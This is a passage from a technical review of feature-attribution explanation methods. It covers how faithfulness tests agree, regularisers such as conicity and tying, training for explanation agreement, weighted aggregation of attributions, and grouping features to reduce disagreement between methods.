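
Deletion and insertion agree well, with an average tau of 0.75. Insertion and soft sufficiency also agree, except on BoolQ with Mistral, where their rankings are nearly opposite. Deletion and soft comprehensiveness both measure what happens when important tokens disappear, yet their average tau is only 0.29, about as weak as the correlation between attention and gradients that started the debate in 2019.

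For unrelated rankings of seven methods, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so any single value could be due to chance. The pattern across the correlations still suggests that soft comprehensiveness is the outlier. It is also the test in which random scores beat every established method on SST-2, so the correlations aren't the only evidence.

Agreement between tests has the same limits as agreement between explanations. Deletion and insertion tests use the same rankings and incomplete texts, so they probably share errors. A test can also favour a method that resembles it, such as Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan say that in theory no method should beat Value Zeroing in deletion and insertion tests based on changes in probability, because it measures the effect of zeroing directly. That holds for one token at a time, but not necessarily for sets of tokens. In their label-based tests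 with Llama, Value Zeroing came first on IMDb and SST-2, just ahead of attention, but it took 45 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention.

### What human judgement can add

Neely and colleagues recommended asking people whether explanations match human intuition for a task. Studies that did this have reached opposite conclusions about which methods are best. For BERT on e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales by mean average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks all the words that people marked above all the words they left unmarked. Input times gradient scored 0.624, occlusion 0.537, sampled Shapley values 0.511 and LIME 0.465, while random scores got 0.297.

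Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They compared attention, two gradient-based methods, a sampling-and-occlusion method and SHAP on English and Italian posts. Only SHAP and the sampling-and-occlusion method gave faithful explanations that matched human expectations, while the gradient-based methods and attention were inconsistent. The studies used different tasks, models and versions of the methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither ranking can serve as general advice.

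Another model can also replace human judges. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a larger Llama model the half of the words that each method ranked highest and asked it to complete the statement. It succeeded with 31% of the selections from last-layer attention, 31% from input times gradient, 20% from Integrated Gradients and 51% from occlusion. Attention, which had looked no better than random in their faithfulness test, beat Integrated Gradients here. The researchers rightly call this a measure of plausibility, because it tests whether the words are informative to another model, not whether the original model used them.

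Atanasova and colleagues also computed explanations for models with random, untrained weights, and the results are the clearest evidence that agreement with people doesn't establish faithfulness. For the LSTM on e-SNLI, the plain gradient's agreement with human rationales was 0.41 before training and 0.50 after it, while random scores reached 0.30. On film reviews, training raised the LSTM's F1 score from 0.36 to 0.57, but the gradient's agreement with human rationales barely changed, from 0.106 to 0.108.

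## Can disagreement be reduced, and does that make explanations more faithful?

Training can bring attention closer to other attribution methods. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that the hidden states of an LSTM tend to point in nearly the same direction. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean hidden state of the text:

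$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k$$

Over 14 tasks, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. This matters because of the deletion formula from the three-word review, in which removing hidden state $t$ changes the logit by $\alpha_t(c_t - z)/(1 - \alpha_t)$. If all hidden states are identical, every content $c_t$ equals $z$, so removing one doesn't change the logit, whatever the attention weights are.

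Their Diversity LSTM therefore adds conicity to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that was 0.5 on most tasks:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

Conicity fell to between 0.04 and 0.24. The table shows the average Pearson's $r$ between attention and two other methods on six of the tasks, with the ordinary LSTM before the slash and the Diversity LSTM after it.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and Integrated Gradients | Accuracy (%) |
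|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.79 | 81.8 / 80.0 |
| IMDb | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.78 | 89.5 / 88.5 |
| Quora | 0.19 / 0.58 | −0.06 / 0.21 | 78.7 / 78.4 |
| SNLI | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.26 | 78.2 / 77.0 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.33 / 0.91 | 99.1 / 100.0 |
| CNN | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.66 | 63.1 / 58.2 |

Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative gain of 64.84% in the correlation between attention and gradients. Tasks whose correlation started near zero inflate this figure, and the median gain is only about 31%. SNLI is the exception. Its conicity fell from 0.56 to 0.12, but attention then agreed less with both methods.

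On the sentiment tasks, the penalty may have worked partly by making the model use less context. A network that processes each word separately reached 80.1% on SST and 88.3% on IMDb, about the same as the Diversity LSTM. But reduced use of context can't be the whole explanation. On bAbI 1, the Diversity LSTM answered every question correctly and its attention agreed much better with gradients, although a network that processes each word separately scored only 42%.

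Mohankumar and colleagues also checked faithfulness with Serrano and Smith's erasure test, which removes hidden states in order of attention. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its prediction until a large share of the states had been removed, while the Diversity LSTM changed its prediction much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the Diversity LSTM's output more. Both results support their claim, but the penalty favours these results by design, because removing states or shuffling weights matters more when the hidden states are distinct, even if the attention weights are poor.

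To test words instead of hidden states, they trained a separate network to select a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. On SST, the ordinary LSTM gave 35% of its attention to the selected words, which made up 24% of the text. The Diversity LSTM gave 62% to a selection that made up 18%. This is better evidence that attention moved towards words the model can use.

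### Do the other methods agree more too?

Jukić and colleagues applied the conicity penalty to a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, and also tested a second penalty, tying, which Tutek and Šnajder had introduced in 2020. Tying keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word:

$$\text{tying}(H, E) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

They measured agreement among Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the SHAP versions of both, but not attention. The table gives the average Pearson's $r$ over all pairs of methods, including related ones, and the F1 score on the test set.

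| Model, task | $r$, no penalty | $r$, conicity | $r$, tying | F1 (none / conicity / tying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.89 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.78 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.89 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.86 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.93 |
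| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.88 |

Tying improved agreement consistently, but conicity lowered $r$ in three of the eight cases, so Jukić and colleagues' conclusion that the penalties consistently improve agreement holds only for tying. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, conicity lowered $r$ but raised Kendall's tau from 0.47 to 0.52, so the direction of the change depends on which correlation coefficient is used. The loss in F1 is small partly because they picked the strongest penalty that kept the validation score within 3 points of the original.

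They infer that entangled hidden states, which mix information from many words, cause both attention's unfaithfulness and the disagreement among other methods. The shared remedy offers some support for this inference, but both problems also occurred in the toy review models, which had no entangled hidden states.

Tying may also work by simplifying the model. If every hidden state equalled its word's embedding, the encoder would add no context, and the model would be much closer to additive. Agreement could therefore rise without any method becoming more accurate. Jukić and colleagues did not test faithfulness separately.

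### Why easy examples are harder to agree on

The lower agreement on easy examples was the reverse of what Jukić and colleagues had expected. They called an example easy if the model classified it correctly in all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so in two or three, and hard if it never did. The values below give the average $r$ without a penalty before the slash and with tying after it. They appear to be for DistilBERT, since they are close to its overall averages.

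| Task | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.74 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| IMDb | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.51 |

They think gradient-based methods have little to measure in easy examples, which contain so much evidence that small changes hardly affect the prediction. In support, they found that the more confident the model was, the less sensitive its internal representation of a text was to changes in the text's word embeddings (average correlation −0.39).

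With tying, this correlation almost disappeared, but the average gap between easy and ambiguous examples fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. If insensitivity to small changes were the main cause, the gap should have closed. Redundancy itself is a more likely cause, because it remains after the hidden states change.

### Training for agreement directly

Schwarzschild and colleagues, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement itself a training goal. Their loss combines the usual classification loss with the correlation between two explanations, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

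$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\,\rho(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\,r(E_1, E_2)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, $r$ is Pearson's, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement, so the minus sign is presumably what they meant. Training requires differentiable explanations, so they used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

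The experiments used small neural networks on three tabular datasets. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on test data. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, the share also rose, from 56% to 79%.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$, test accuracy (in per cent) was:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement |
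|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

On California Housing, the network lost about half of its accuracy advantage over a linear model, although the drop in accuracy looks small. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and only Pearson's correlation in the loss, the network's accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

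To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. By chance alone, this would happen more than 98% of the time. Training for agreement reduced the rate in 12 of 18 combinations of method and dataset, with the largest drop for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, from 43.1% to 0.1%. The rate increased in five, all on California Housing, where SHAP's rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

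Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training does not corrupt explanations. Their test supports a narrower claim, that most methods can still separate useless features from useful ones. It doesn't measure whether the methods rank the useful features correctly.

The networks also became closer to linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted a linear function to the network's output on random planes through the data, and its average error fell as $\lambda$ rose. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement. They conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to improve agreement. But weight decay may have lowered the error just by shrinking the outputs. Halving every output halves the error of the best linear fit without making the function any straighter or changing any ranking.

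Greater agreement also allows two methods to be either more accurate or more wrong together. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the increase in agreement from 56% to 79% corresponds to a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.12 to 0.58. By the triangle inequality, their highest possible average tau with any correct ranking then rises from 0.56 to 0.79, but the lowest possible falls from −0.56 to −0.79. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, likewise warns that methods in high agreement can be wrong together.

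Even accurate explanations of the retrained network describe only that network. A bank that retrains its credit model for agreement still can't explain the loans it refused using the old model. Matching the old model's predictions would not solve this, because models with the same predictions can have different attributions, a case that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines. *EXAGREE* (2024) deliberately uses such differences, searching among models of nearly equal accuracy for one whose explanation matches what stakeholders expect. The paper acknowledges a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility.

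### Averaging explanations

Averaging leaves the model unchanged and combines the explanations instead. In 2019, Rieger and Hansen proposed taking the plain mean of several methods' scores. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, compared this with weights chosen separately for each prediction. They measured faithfulness by infidelity, the average squared difference between the effect that the scores $\phi$ predict for a random change $I$ and the effect it actually has:

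$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\big(I^\top \phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\big]$$

Lower is better. In the review with "dull", "lifeless" and "slow", let $I$ remove one word at random:

| Explanation | dull | lifeless | slow | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.135 |
| Average of the two | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

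Decker and colleagues prove that the infidelity of a weighted average of explanations equals the weighted average of their infidelities minus a term that measures how much they differ. In this example, that is 0.068 − 0.034 = 0.034. Disagreement therefore lowers the combination's infidelity, but the theorem only guarantees that the combination is at least as good as the methods are on average. Here, leave-one-out alone is better than the combination.

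The same happened on real models. Decker and colleagues combined seven methods, none of them attention, on five image classifiers. The plain mean never had lower infidelity than the best single method, but the combination with weights optimised for infidelity had the lowest on all five classifiers. On ResNet-18, infidelity was 2.928 for the plain mean, 2.916 for the best single method and 2.595 for the optimised weights. Decker and colleagues chose the weights using 50 random changes and tested them on 200 new ones.

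The best weights also depend on the test used to optimise them. In the example, they give the Shapley value zero weight if the test removes one word at a time, and leave-one-out zero weight if it always removes all three. Decker and colleagues therefore tried other tests. The combination stayed ahead when they replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean colour instead of blurring them. But when they removed the top 10% or 20% of pixels from images for ResNet-18, guided backpropagation alone did better than the combination optimised for infidelity. They also caution that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combination.

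The average score of 0.225 for "dull" happens to equal the score a LIME-style method would give if it kept each word with a probability of ¾, but nobody set out to measure that. It is neither the effect of deleting the word nor the word's share of the output. Sarpong and Commey's conditions for comparing methods, such as a shared baseline, also make sense for averaging them. Averaging independent estimates of the same Shapley values meets these conditions because it reduces sampling error without changing what is measured.

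*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) weights attribution methods by how much they agree with one another. It converts each method's scores to ranks and gives a method more weight if examples with similar explanations under that method also have similar explanations under the others. This favours the majority, so two related methods can outweigh a more accurate one.

They tested faithfulness by using the combined ranks to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the five most similar examples, and checking whether its predictions improved. This test does not involve the explained model, and the features that help one model predict need not be those that another model used. They used eight datasets, including two of text. Weighting by the combined ranks for individual predictions matched or beat weighting by a plain average of ranks on seven datasets.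 But it beat using no feature weights on only two and did worse on three.

*WISCA* (2025), a consensus method for tabular data, weights explanations partly by how reliable the prediction is. For regression, it gives less weight to an explanation when the prediction is far from the true value. This may help summarise which features predict the outcome, but it gives less weight to explanations of the errors that a developer may most want to understand.

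*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) objects that *AGREE* and Schwarzschild and colleagues' training are both based on the assumption that consensus is always desirable and achievable. When two methods correctly measure different things, combining them discards information.

### Changing what the scores describe

Some disagreements disappear when the explanation treats groups of features as single units. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups of features cause disagreement among the explanation methods they study and among faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, one explanation scores best on all the metrics.

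In the review model, if "dull" and "lifeless" form one group, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give 0.9 to the group and 0.1 to "slow". The model hasn't changed, and each score is correct by its method's definition, but the explanation no longer separates "dull" from "lifeless". The plain gradient still gives the group 0, because a small change to both words has no effect.

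*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge et al., 2024) instead divides the inputs into regions where the model is approximately additive. In the review model, "dull" would score 0 in the region of reviews that contain "lifeless" and 0.9 in the region of reviews that don't, so a reader needs to know the region to interpret the score.

Both approaches have been tried mainly outside text, with Laberge and Ahmad using tables and images. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a simpler division for text summarisation, explaining an article in segments. If $k$ stays the same, shorter segments also raise the top-$k$ agreement expected by chance.

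Removing interactions doesn't always eliminate disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026), which searches for regions where explanations agree, shows that dependence between features can cause disagreement even about a feature that enters the model linearly. This is again the problem of how to define a feature's absence, and grouping "dull" with "lifeless" would not settle which definition a reader wants.
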